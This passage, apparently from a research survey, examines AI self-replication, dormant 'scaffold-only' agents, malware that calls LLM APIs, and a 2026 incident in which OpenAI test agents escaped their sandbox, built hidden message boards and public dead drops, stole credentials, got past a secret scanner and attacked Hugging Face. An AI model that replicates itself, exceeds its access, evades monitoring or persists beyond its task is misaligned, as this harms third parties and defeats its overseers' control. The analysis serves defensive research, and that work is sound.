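| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
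| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Some of these figures depend heavily on whether refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, but in 15% of all runs. Air and colleagues also found that Qwen's refusals were inconsistent and depended on how they described the task.

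Every working copy in the Claude and GPT runs used Qwen's weights, so the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 does not measure how often Claude copied itself.

The older Claude models mostly failed at the steps that a scaffold-only copy would skip. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs it did not refuse, transferred the weights in 32 and finished with six working copies. Both might have succeeded much more often at installing a small scaffold that calls an API, but nobody tested this. Such a copy would need an API key that worked from the new machine.

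One part of the experiment resembles dormancy. After a successful run in the container tests, Air and colleagues saved a snapshot of the target machine's files. They later loaded it and had the installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B agent attack another target. The agent produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and, when it did not refuse, 6% at the third. A stored agent could thus resume the sequence after a pause, though it succeeded less often than the first agent and faced different targets. Each snapshot contained the full weights, however, so this was not a scaffold-only agent.

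Air and colleagues kept the container tests on an isolated network. They rented all the machines for the chain that crossed several countries, and they ended that chain after three steps.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* compares other ways a model can reproduce. A model can copy its weight file, copy the weights with random changes, or train a new model. In the simplest version of the last method, a tiny model outputs a "genome", a program that builds and trains another model to output the same program. The first genome was 1,791 bytes and produced a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring genomes were exact copies.

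With a genome like this, an agent stored without weights might not have to depend on an API. A repository could hold the 1,791 bytes and no weights, and anyone with a suitable computer could create the model from them without an API key. However, the resulting model can only output its genome, so it is no use as an agent.

Larger models lose much of their knowledge when they reproduce through training. In a test from the same paper, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, generated text to train a successor. After two billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), the successor had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. This took about two days on a data-centre GPU, and the parent's weights had to be available throughout to produce the training text. The paper's tiny models ran in a sandbox that blocked network access and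 prevented them from starting other processes or reading one another's folders. None of the paper's modes of reproduction copies only the scaffold.

### Copies that depend on an API

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as copying the weights, the code and the runtime environment, as does *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). But Zhang and colleagues applied this definition only to models with open weights. For the commercial models, a copy consisted of the agent system and its configuration, and it called the model through an external API. Their experiment with commercial models therefore tested copying without weights.

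Zhang and colleagues placed each agent in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs a service as a set of identical copies across several machines. The agent had permission to start more copies of itself, but its instructions never mentioned copying. In one setting, its load became too high and it had to bring it back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies, and the agent had to keep its service available. They ran ten trials per setting with 21 setups, made up of 18 models, three of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning.

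The six setups using commercial models made at least one copy in 90% to 100% of trials under high load and in 70% to 100% when copies were disappearing. In the second setting, a full success meant starting a separate deployment that the automatic process would not remove. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did this in 70% of trials, while o4-mini never did. Among the 15 open-weight setups, only DeepSeek-V3 (50%) and one version of Qwen3-32B (10%) succeeded.

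Having small copies that started quickly may have helped the commercial models, but the models may also have just been better at the task. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues were more interested in excess than in success. Their overuse rate is the share of trials in which the agent made more copies than the task required:

OR = (trials with too many copies) ÷ (all trials).

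Claude Sonnet 4 had an overuse rate of 0% under high load and 90% when copies were disappearing. GPT-4o exceeded the limit in one of its ten high-load trials, but made 38 copies across all ten. If its other nine trials each produced two copies, as every Claude Sonnet 4 trial did, the trial that exceeded the limit produced 20.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues define their total count as all the copies an agent made, yet they report a total of zero for Qwen-2.5-72B in the second setting, where it made a copy in 80% of trials. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying completely when the instructions forbade using the cluster's resources. Their table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped but Claude Sonnet 4 still made a copy in every trial.

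I would be cautious about the paper's description of this behaviour as an escape. The agents were told to keep a service running and were allowed to start copies, and the scoring treated a new deployment as the correct solution. The excess copies are better evidence of a problem, since the task did not call for them. Starting a copy is also much easier in a cluster that already has the necessary software than on an unfamiliar machine.

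Zhang and colleagues argue that 20 copies that call an API and 20 copies that run their own models pose a similar risk to the system. This is reasonable for the load on the cluster and the difficulty of monitoring so many processes, but less convincing for loss of control. If the API copies share one key, the provider can stop them all by revoking it, whereas somebody would have to find and shut down each copy that runs its own model. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in an isolated cloud environment and did not test the effect of revoking a key.

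*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) counts a copy of the agent's code or program file as replication and does not require the agent to copy a model. The benchmark's five tasks require the agent to copy its own code within a folder, start a new process, keep a process running after the original has ended, schedule a later relaunch, and copy its code to a neighbouring container. The containers had 1,024 MB of disk space and a network traffic limit of 10,240 KB, which is far too little for the weights of a large model but enough for a hundred copies of a 100 kB agent.

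The agents passed 26 of the 40 combinations of eight models and five tasks, or 65%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks. Grok 4 passed three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 passed two each.

Raizada and colleagues also calculate a score for each task, which comes to

R = 100 · g · D · V · S · I · e^(−P).

Here g reflects success or partial progress, D the number of generations of copies, V speed, S how little detectable activity the agent caused, I the quality of its reasoning and tool use, and P its use of resources. The overall score is a weak indicator of whether an agent can replicate. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and shared first place with 52.76.

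The relaunch task is the closest these benchmarks come to testing sleep and restart. The agent must set up a scheduled job that starts either the agent or a harmless script at regular intervals. At least three models passed it, since three passed every task. But a pass doesn't show that the agent itself restarted, because scheduling a script that writes the time to a file would be enough, and that script needs no model, memory or API key.

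### A test of dormancy and restart

No published test appears to cover the full sequence in which a scaffold-only copy stops, stays dormant and then restarts through an API. Existing tests each cover part of it.

| Test | What moves or gets copied | Does the result need a commercial API? | Is there a pause and restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhao | Identity, memory and body | Yes, in the Codex and Claude runs | Yes, with an operator |
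| RepliBench | No complete copy | Depends on the task | Tests persistence separately |
| Air and colleagues | Weights, harness and prompt | No | Yes, from snapshots that include weights |
| *Self-Replicating Language Models* | Weights, or a program that trains them | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, commercial models | Agent system and configuration | Yes | No |
| Raizada and colleagues | Code or program file | Not required for a pass | Scheduled relaunch of the agent or a script |

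Researchers could run most of the missing test in an afternoon. They wouldn't need to wait long before restarting the agent, because the length of the pause doesn't change the model's input. They could stop an agent in the middle of a harmless task, move its folder to a clean machine and start the scaffold without further help. They could then change the restart conditions one at a time, such as by cancelling the key or withdrawing the model.

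If the link-checking agent stops after 40 of its 100 pages, a perfect restart begins at page 41 and takes 60 more checks. If the agent needs 75, it has repeated 15. If it starts again from page 1, the scaffold and the key have survived but the memory hasn't helped. The test should therefore record separately whether the agent restarted, whether it finished the task and how much work it repeated.

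Several comparisons would help to explain the results:

- An agent that never stops shows how often the task succeeds without a restart.
- A restart with no memory files shows how much the stored notes contribute.
- A restart on a newer model shows what a change of model costs, and Goyal and Ray's ratio could express the loss.
- A restart with a cancelled key should fail at its first model call. If it doesn't, the agent has another route to a model.

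Ten trials of each would detect only large differences. Restart rates of 30% and 50% would probably produce about three and five successes, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

How long a key keeps working in a real public repository depends on what scanners and providers do over months, so it can't be measured in a laboratory. Researchers could instead place test agents in public repositories with the providers' agreement. Each agent would need a key with a low spending limit and a fixed expiry date, and tools that can't affect anyone else's systems. The main results would be the share of agents that could still restart after a day, a month and a year, and the first condition that failed for each of the others.

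## Malware samples that call a model over an API

Some malware already uses a language model without carrying the model's weights. It carries prompts and usually an API key, runs on a victim's computer, sends text to a model hosted elsewhere and acts on the reply. Of the programs security analysts have been able to examine, this malware most closely resembles a scaffold-only agent. Attackers have used at least some of it on real targets.

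The resemblance is only partial, because a person normally picks the victims, launches the program and collects whatever it steals. The model has a narrow task, such as writing a few commands or choosing from a short menu. These programs also keep little or no memory, because they can read what they need from the machine they are on. A program that copies documents from any computer it lands on has no earlier work to resume, unlike the link-checking agent, which needs its notes to continue from page 41.

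### The SentinelLABS hunt

In 2025 researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, searched for this kind of malware by looking for API keys and prompts. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that such malware depends on both, and that its developers often write them directly into the code.

The first method is to search for API keys, which each provider issues in its own format. OpenAI's, for example, contain a recognisable encoded identifier. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro wrote search patterns for these formats and used them in a year-long retrospective search of VirusTotal, a service where people upload files for antivirus checks. They found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 distinct keys.

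Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, reports that most of these samples were leaks with no malicious purpose. A developer might cause such a leak by leaving a key in an ordinary program. A key is evidence that a program can call a model, but it doesn't indicate what the program uses the model for.

The second method, prompt hunting, looks for the instructions that malware sends to the model. These often appear as whole sentences inside a compiled program because they must be in language the model can process. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched programs for typical prompt structures, then used lightweight language models to classify whether each prompt was malicious.

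A classifier can still produce mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose that 20 of 7,000 files are malicious, and that the classifier flags 90% of the malicious files and 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 18 malicious files and about 140 harmless ones, so only

18 ÷ (18 + 140) ≈ 0.11,

or 11%, of its warnings are correct. These rates are invented, but with anything like them an analyst would have to read every flagged prompt. That is still far less work than examining 7,000 programs.

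The researchers used prompt hunting to find a set of tools they named MalTerminal. Its main program runs on Windows and calls OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Related scripts show a human operator a menu. The set also includes a scanner called FalconShield, which uses GPT to check whether code is malicious.

Nobody has found evidence that anyone deployed MalTerminal. The Hacker News (2025) notes that it could be a proof of concept or a tool for a red team, a group that tests an organisation's security by attacking its systems with permission. The scanner fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

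MalTerminal uses a version of OpenAI's chat API that OpenAI has since deprecated, which suggests that it is an early sample. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro think it may be the earliest known malware with a built-in connection to a language model. Its reliance on the old API may prevent it from running now, even with a valid key, just as a dormant agent can fail to run if its model has been retired.

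The hunt also turned up many other tools. Paganini lists an agent that searches for information about people, an assistant for penetration testers, a program that operates a phone by analysing its screen, and tools that find or insert vulnerabilities in code. Several of these seem closer to a general-purpose agent than MalTerminal is, and some have legitimate uses.

### LameHug and PromptLock

LameHug has stronger evidence of use in real attacks. Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 after attackers emailed it as an attachment. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) calls it the earliest known sample of AI-integrated malware. MalTerminal may be older, but LameHug became publicly known first.

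Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes how LameHug works. The victim opens what appears to be an image generator or an official document. In the background, the program sends fixed prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, through Hugging Face's API. The model returns Windows commands, which the program runs. One prompt produces commands to collect information about the computer, and another produces commands to gather documents into one folder. Ordinary code then sends the results to the attackers' server.

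LameHug apparently never sends the results back to the model, so they can't inform the model's next output as they would in an agent loop. It uses the model more like a single call to a translation service than like an agent.

A scan of Hugging Face's hub would have found Qwen2.5-Coder, a legitimate open-weights model, and nothing linking it to LameHug. SentinelLABS counted 284 Hugging Face keys in LameHug, so cancelling one would not have stopped the malware. Hugging Face could cancel them all, but other companies may host the same model, and the attackers could build a new version that calls one of them. Copies already on victims' machines would probably keep calling the old address and fail.

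Writers often mention PromptLock alongside LameHug, but Paganini reports that PromptLock ran its model locally. It used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. PromptLock also sends its requests over an API, but Ollama provides that API on a local machine, so OpenAI has no key to revoke.

PromptLock is therefore similar to the worm that Guan and colleagues built, at least with respect to revocation. It is also harder to hide than LameHug, because a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 GB even at half a byte per parameter, whereas LameHug needs only its own code and an internet connection.

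### Families that call Gemini

When malware calls Gemini, Google can examine both the malware and its use of the model, because Google employs malware analysts and runs the model. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, a script that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software is less likely to recognise it. The script was unfinished, limited its own calls to Gemini and had no demonstrated ability to break into a device. Google disabled the associated assets.

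HONESTCUE, malware that Google first observed in September 2025, asks Gemini for the source code of a small downloader that it lacks, then compiles and runs the reply (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, February 2026). Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. The same report says Google disabled the accounts or other assets of several other attackers, but mentions no such action against HONESTCUE.

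PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified, comes closer to being an agent. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a loop in which the malware sends Gemini a goal and a text description of the phone's screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap at a given position, and the malware performs it, then sends the new state of the screen. The goal comes from a separate part of the program, so the developers could give the same loop other tasks.

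PROMPTSPY needs few notes because the phone's screen shows the current state of its work. If a phone has become inactive, the operators can relaunch the malware by sending a message through Google's Firebase service. This reactivation depends on an operator and on a program still installed on the victim's phone, whereas a scaffold-only agent in a repository has no installed program to relaunch.

PROMPTSPY's developers also prepared for losing their API keys. The first key is built into the program, but the operators can replace it through the channel they use for other instructions. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it on Google Play. This doesn't prevent the operators from sending a key from a new account to phones already infected.

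The new key might still fail if it comes from a new account, because PROMPTSPY calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Google has limited its 2.5 models to customers who were already using them. The operators might avoid this problem if they can also change the model's name remotely.

### Four models and a victim's key

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware from September 2026 that depends even less on any one provider. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, named it CLOSEDQUORUM. It is a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Most malware of this type waits for commands from a server the attacker controls, but CLOSEDQUORUM gets its decisions from commercial models.

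The program asks up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or making the malware survive a reboot. It counts the replies as votes and carries out the most popular action. It breaks ties by going through the models in the order listed and taking the first usable answer.

Suppose that DeepSeek and Gemini vote to steal data, while Qwen and Mistral vote to survive a reboot. DeepSeek's vote breaks the tie, so the program steals data. If DeepSeek cancels the program's key, the program keeps running, and the remaining models vote two to one for surviving a reboot.

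CLOSEDQUORUM is a partial exception to the first difference between malware and a scaffold-only agent, because it needs no commands from a person once it is on a machine. But somebody still has to put it there and collect the stolen data, and the models can choose only from actions the developer has already written.

Talos has not confirmed that anyone has deployed the implant. The public version contains placeholder keys, so Fetterman worked out the design by reading the code and could not watch a complete run. Talos connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud, which makes it less likely that the program is a harmless experiment. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, Talos believes the developer plans to offer the program as a service and add each customer's keys when building their copy.

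In October 2026 Talos reported another program, NIK C2, which this time it had observed in the wild. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, describes it as a command-and-control framework (software attackers use to direct infected machines) with built-in AI. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, adds that it can fall back on its victims’ OpenAI keys.

The conditions for a restart list a computer and a key separately, but a scaffold-only agent with this ability could get both from a computer that already holds somebody's key. Cancelling every key in the agent's repository would then not guarantee that the agent stayed dormant. The key's owner would receive the bill, and OpenAI would at first see calls from a legitimate customer's account.

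### Whether cancelling the keys disables the malware

The public record says more about which companies took action than about what happened to the malware afterwards.

| Family | Model and route | Known effect of cancelling access |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 through OpenAI's API | No cancellation reported |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's API | No cancellation reported, and it carried over 200 keys |
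| PromptLock | gpt-oss:20b, run locally | No commercial key to cancel |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini through Google's API | Google disabled its assets while it was still unfinished |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini through Google's API | No cancellation reported |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini through Google's API | Google disabled its assets, but operators can send new keys |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four commercial models | Public version has only placeholder keys |
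| NIK C2 | Can use OpenAI's API | Victims' keys could replace a cancelled key |

The claim that revoking API access disables these malware families is mainly an inference from how the programs work. No published account describes a test in which someone runs the malware, cancels its key and runs it again. Google's phrase "disabling the assets" could mean that it cancelled keys, closed accounts or did both.

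The simplest programs would very likely stop working if the API provider cancelled every key. Without a model's reply, LameHug has no commands to run, MalTerminal has no attack code to execute, and HONESTCUE cannot build its downloader. PROMPTSPY would lose its automatic control of the phone's screen but would probably keep some of its other functions, including remote access by its operators, as a more conventional backdoor.

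CLOSEDQUORUM has API keys for four providers. If each key independently had the 30% chance of lasting a year assumed earlier, the chance of at least one lasting that long would be about 76%. It would be much lower if an analyst reported all four at once. According to SC Media, refusals, usage limits, badly formed replies and closed accounts could also halt an attack. The models may refuse more readily than usual because CLOSEDQUORUM's prompt openly tells them to act as a malware strategist.

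LameHug, PROMPTSPY, CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2 can all continue after losing a key. Eight families are too few to show how common this is, especially since researchers tend to publish the ones with new features. Still, future malware may keep working after a provider cancels a single key.

An operator can also replace a cancelled key by buying a stolen one whose owner doesn't know about the theft. In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in stolen keys, some of which attackers collect by exploiting weaknesses in open-source AI tools. A dormant agent would need a person or another program to buy a key for it.

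### How much the hunts can find

Defenders can search for embedded keys and prompts even before a model has written the malicious code. But a search for embedded keys will mostly find malware that embeds its keys, even if other kinds are common. The size of this selection effect depends on how much better the search detects malware with embedded keys than malware without them.

Let q be the share of all model-calling malware that stores its keys openly. If researchers find a share a of that malware and a share b of the rest, then the share of their finds with open keys is

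F = qa ÷ [qa + (1 − q)b].

Suppose that half of all such malware stores its keys openly, and that researchers find 80% of it but only 5% of the rest. This gives

F = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.025) ≈ 0.94.

About 94% of the samples found would have open keys, even though only half of the malware does. The finding that this malware is fragile has the same weakness, because a program with one fixed key is easy to find this way and easy to cut off.

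VirusTotal also introduces selection bias, because it contains only files that somebody has uploaded. An attack tool that stays on its owner's server may never appear there. A dormant agent in a public repository might not either, since people don't normally submit folders of notes and scripts for antivirus checks.

*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents Talos's newer, broader method, a free toolkit that searches information about files, such as text extracted from them and records of their behaviour in a test environment, without downloading the files. It has up to 24 search filters. Some look for the web addresses of model providers or for common AI programming libraries, and others for text meant to mislead an AI-based malware scanner. One filter looks for signs of a local model, including the names of weight formats, and could therefore help find programs like PromptLock.

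CAIRN then sorts the results into three tiers. The first means only that a file contains traces of AI use. The second requires a combination of traces that suggests the program uses AI in an attack, and the third is for known malware families. According to Al Bayan's *لا تحتاج إلى هاكر.. برمجية خبيثة تستعين بـ4 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للهجوم*, Talos found about 20 additional samples of AI-related malware while developing and testing the toolkit. This suggests that the publicly described families are only part of what exists, though it doesn't show how large a part.

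The first tier would catch almost any scaffold-only agent, because the scaffold has to contain a provider's address, either directly or in a library. It would also catch ordinary chatbots and coding assistants for the same reason. The second tier is more useful against malware, but an agent that was checking links when it stopped might have no attack features to detect.

Prompts can be misleading too. CLOSEDQUORUM's instructions are plainly malicious, but Google judged that HONESTCUE's prompts would probably look harmless to anyone who read them without the surrounding program. A classifier given only such prompts has little evidence of malice. It would have the same problem with a memory file that lists an agent's unfinished work in neutral terms.

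An address that looks like a model API's can also be a false lead. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic, analyzed malware whose control server imitates the address format of a chat model's API. The malware's messages contain encoded text instead of the usual model name and conversation history, and Akamai found no sign of a model behind the address. The attackers probably chose the format to blend in with normal AI traffic. Checking the content of requests can expose the imitation, because traffic to all 151 real API addresses that Akamai examined among its customers roughly followed the standard format.

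### Three text files that rebuilt a server

An attack in March 2026 had memory, which most malware that calls a model lacks. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes research by the security company TrendAI on a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic through a server that the agent had built. The model ran on Google's servers, and he gave it instructions in ordinary Russian.

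Three plain text files of about 5 KB in total described the operation. One held a prompt intended to bypass the model's safety rules, another explained how the system worked, and the third explained how to move it to another server. When security software began blocking connections to the old server, the criminal opened a new session and told the agent to study the migration guide. The agent unpacked a small archive of code, set up the new server and fixed several errors. The first version was running within six minutes.

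The files total about a twentieth of the 100 kB assumed earlier for a scaffold-only agent, partly because Gemini CLI supplied most of the scaffold and the server's code was in the archive. They also held general instructions rather than a full record of past work, but a session with no other memory of the operation could use them to continue it. A capable model from another company might have been able to do so too.

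For a time after the move, the infected computers were split between the old server and the new one. Gemini identified the problem and generated an instruction for the criminal to shut down the old server. Zhao and Zhao's rule that only one copy of an agent may continue is meant to prevent a similar conflict, but here a person had to enforce it.

The criminal was present throughout, so this was not a dormant agent that restarted by itself. Without him, nothing would have run the instructions in the three files. TrendAI attributed 89% of the text in the month's logs to Gemini and 11% to him, but his share included the decisions to start the sessions and to move the server.

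## Incident reports: agents that left their working files in public or shared storage

In 2026, agents at OpenAI left notes, code and credentials in shared storage without a person asking them to, and later agents used what they found. In the Gemini CLI case, by contrast, the criminal chose what went into his three text files and when to use them. The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test, and in July some of them got out of their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and several outside groups have published accounts of the incident that describe the stored files in unusual detail.

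The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of them went unsolved by every model, and some of those are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the note-sharing therefore came from agents that were stuck and looking for another way to pass.

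### Notes on a package server

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate them from one another and, in many cases, from the internet. Many of these agents could still use a shared set of credentials to reach an internal server running Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents came to use this server as a message board.

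An agent first wrote a file there on 20 April. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking others to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The shared credentials already allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

OpenAI later found similar behaviour elsewhere in its training records. An agent would write a note to shared storage, often as external memory or to test how the storage worked. Other agents would then find the note and start using the same place to collaborate.

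The notes could also outlast the model that wrote them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 11 June OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model, which had access to the server and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left there.

On 4 July the agents' heavy use disabled the server. Responders took it offline the next day, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI started a new server with none of the old messages. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had started another board on the new server. According to Willison, the new board used a part of the server that required no login, so revoking the old credentials could not have prevented it.

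The model's training probably explains the new board, since OpenAI had wiped the old notes. OpenAI says the model behind most of the activity had trained while the first board was in use, and that this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. The habit seems to have survived in the weights. A scaffold-only agent has no such backup, because its owner can't train a commercial model just by leaving files in a repository. If somebody deletes every copy of those files, nothing specific to that agent remains.

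### The July message board

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the new board. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

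The agents could create folders on the server, and they used the folder names as messages. Names have limited space, so an agent that wanted to share a whole file cut it into pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. The investigators identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, or

1,048,169 ÷ 5,855 ≈ 179

entries per file on average. They could decode 4,489 of the files, about 77%.

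Storing a file in this way is fragile, because a single missing piece can spoil it. Suppose that every file had exactly 179 pieces and that each piece independently had a 0.15% chance of being missing. The share of complete files would be

0.9985¹⁷⁹ ≈ 0.76,

so very rare losses would be enough to produce roughly the failure rate that the investigators saw. Real files varied in size, and some transfers may simply have stopped halfway. An agent that keeps its memory in ordinary text files doesn't have this problem.

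The board's clearest example of inherited memory involves two agents with the same task. The first started the board to ask for help after concluding that the task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with a much larger budget for model output and asked for the first agent's full notes. The first agent posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. In its written reasoning, the second agent referred to its "predecessor" and noted that it could skip a check the first had already made. It later assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

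This handover worked as memory files are meant to, at least for that one check. Wijk and colleagues didn't measure how much work it saved overall. No restart took place; both agents were running at the time, and the first was still active later that day.

The agents' sandboxes occasionally crashed and reset, and some agents apparently began backing up their notes on the board to preserve them. These backups saved state for the agents' own later use, as a dormant agent's memory files do. But OpenAI had started the runs and was still paying for them, so the agents didn't have to find a new computer or a new source of model output after a reset.

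Other agents left small scripts running that posted to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped. Wijk and colleagues count 351 such messages. The scripts contained no model, so they could record events but not decide how to respond.

The agents also had trouble knowing which notes to trust, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 of them published a key for checking their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. This was only partly effective, because at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

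A scaffold-only agent would have a similar problem if its repository contained credentials for editing the agent's files. Anyone who could read the repository could use them to rewrite the agent's notes, and a model that later received those notes would have no built-in way to tell which lines were original.

Activity on the board fell sharply after about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them, because the agents hadn't discussed any shared deadline. Their messages stayed on the server, and some time after 13 July another group of agents found the board and copied the signing system. The agents that invented the system may no longer have been running by then.

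The investigators relied heavily on AI to read this material, giving much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found errors that they had missed for some time. The message counts are fairly safe from such errors because they come mostly from pattern matching on the stored entries, but the accounts of why particular agents did things are less certain.

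### Dead drops on public sites

The package server was internal to OpenAI, but the agents also used storage that anyone on the internet could read. They had found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset, and could use those accounts to create and change repositories.

During the attack, agents left commands in a public Hugging Face dataset. A script on the Hugging Face machines they had taken over checked the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face timeline that describes the same arrangement. The model remained on OpenAI's computers, and the script was ordinary code that waited for new commands.

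Because the dataset was public, any agent with its address could read the files left there. On the evening of 11 July, an agent in a separate test run read four result files that had come from the compromised machines, without any direct contact with those machines.

The agents had a second storage location outside OpenAI. By 9 July they had leaked credentials for a user's account on another company's file-hosting service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They kept code, further credentials and replies from other services there until 13 July. Taking down any single storage location would therefore have slowed the agents but probably not stopped them.

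Strangers could also read the dead drops. In *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside researchers describe how they traced some of the agents' scripts to particular datasets under two similarly named accounts. The material they found included keys that the agents were stealing, which a malicious reader could have taken. When the researchers found the keys, they stopped and contacted Hugging Face.

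### What HiddenLayer recovered

While two of these repositories were still public, the security company HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them (about 94%), according to its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). The page for its full study, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, lists 547 objects, with the same number retrieved.

The uploads took place over 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, at about one object a minute. The collection covers about 8% of the campaign, which lasted roughly 108 hours, and not all activity in those 8 hours and 36 minutes passed through these two repositories.

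HiddenLayer found the source code of the agents' tools, command output, and files stolen from Hugging Face. A scan for model weights would not be expected to flag any of these. A scan for secrets could have flagged some of them, because the files included a temporary key for Amazon's cloud, tokens for other services and a database password.

An agent put the cloud key in the repository two to three hours after Amazon had issued it, while it still worked. The key expired at 00:13 UTC that night, so anyone who copied it had between three and a little over four hours to use it. The database password had no expiry date, so an agent that restarted a year later could still use it unless somebody had changed it. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them.

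None of the credentials HiddenLayer describes is a model API key, the kind a scaffold-only agent most needs. The agents may have held some, since OpenAI's timeline lists "dozens of third-party API keys" for unnamed services among the things they took from Hugging Face on 12 July. But no published account describes an agent using a stolen key to pay for its own model, and these agents didn't need to, because OpenAI was already running them.

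A secret scanner blocked at least one upload. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent's reasoning about a scanner that began rejecting files containing a database token after earlier files had passed. Much of the material HiddenLayer recovered was encrypted, so neither a scanner nor HiddenLayer could read it.

Taking down a public repository may not remove the last copy of an agent. Hugging Face had sent all the files in the collection to VirusTotal for malware scanning, and researchers who subscribe to VirusTotal can still get them. This helps defenders, because a hosting site may send VirusTotal an agent's folder that nobody would have submitted by hand.

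One set of five files came from an earlier security test that an AI agent had taken. It holds feedback from a checker, private notes on strategy, a full session transcript, a summary and an error log. The agents had copied the files from Hugging Face's systems, apparently in search of clues about the test. The files resemble an agent's memory, and a new session could learn a lot from them, but the agents had not saved them to resume their own work.

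### The same work at least three times

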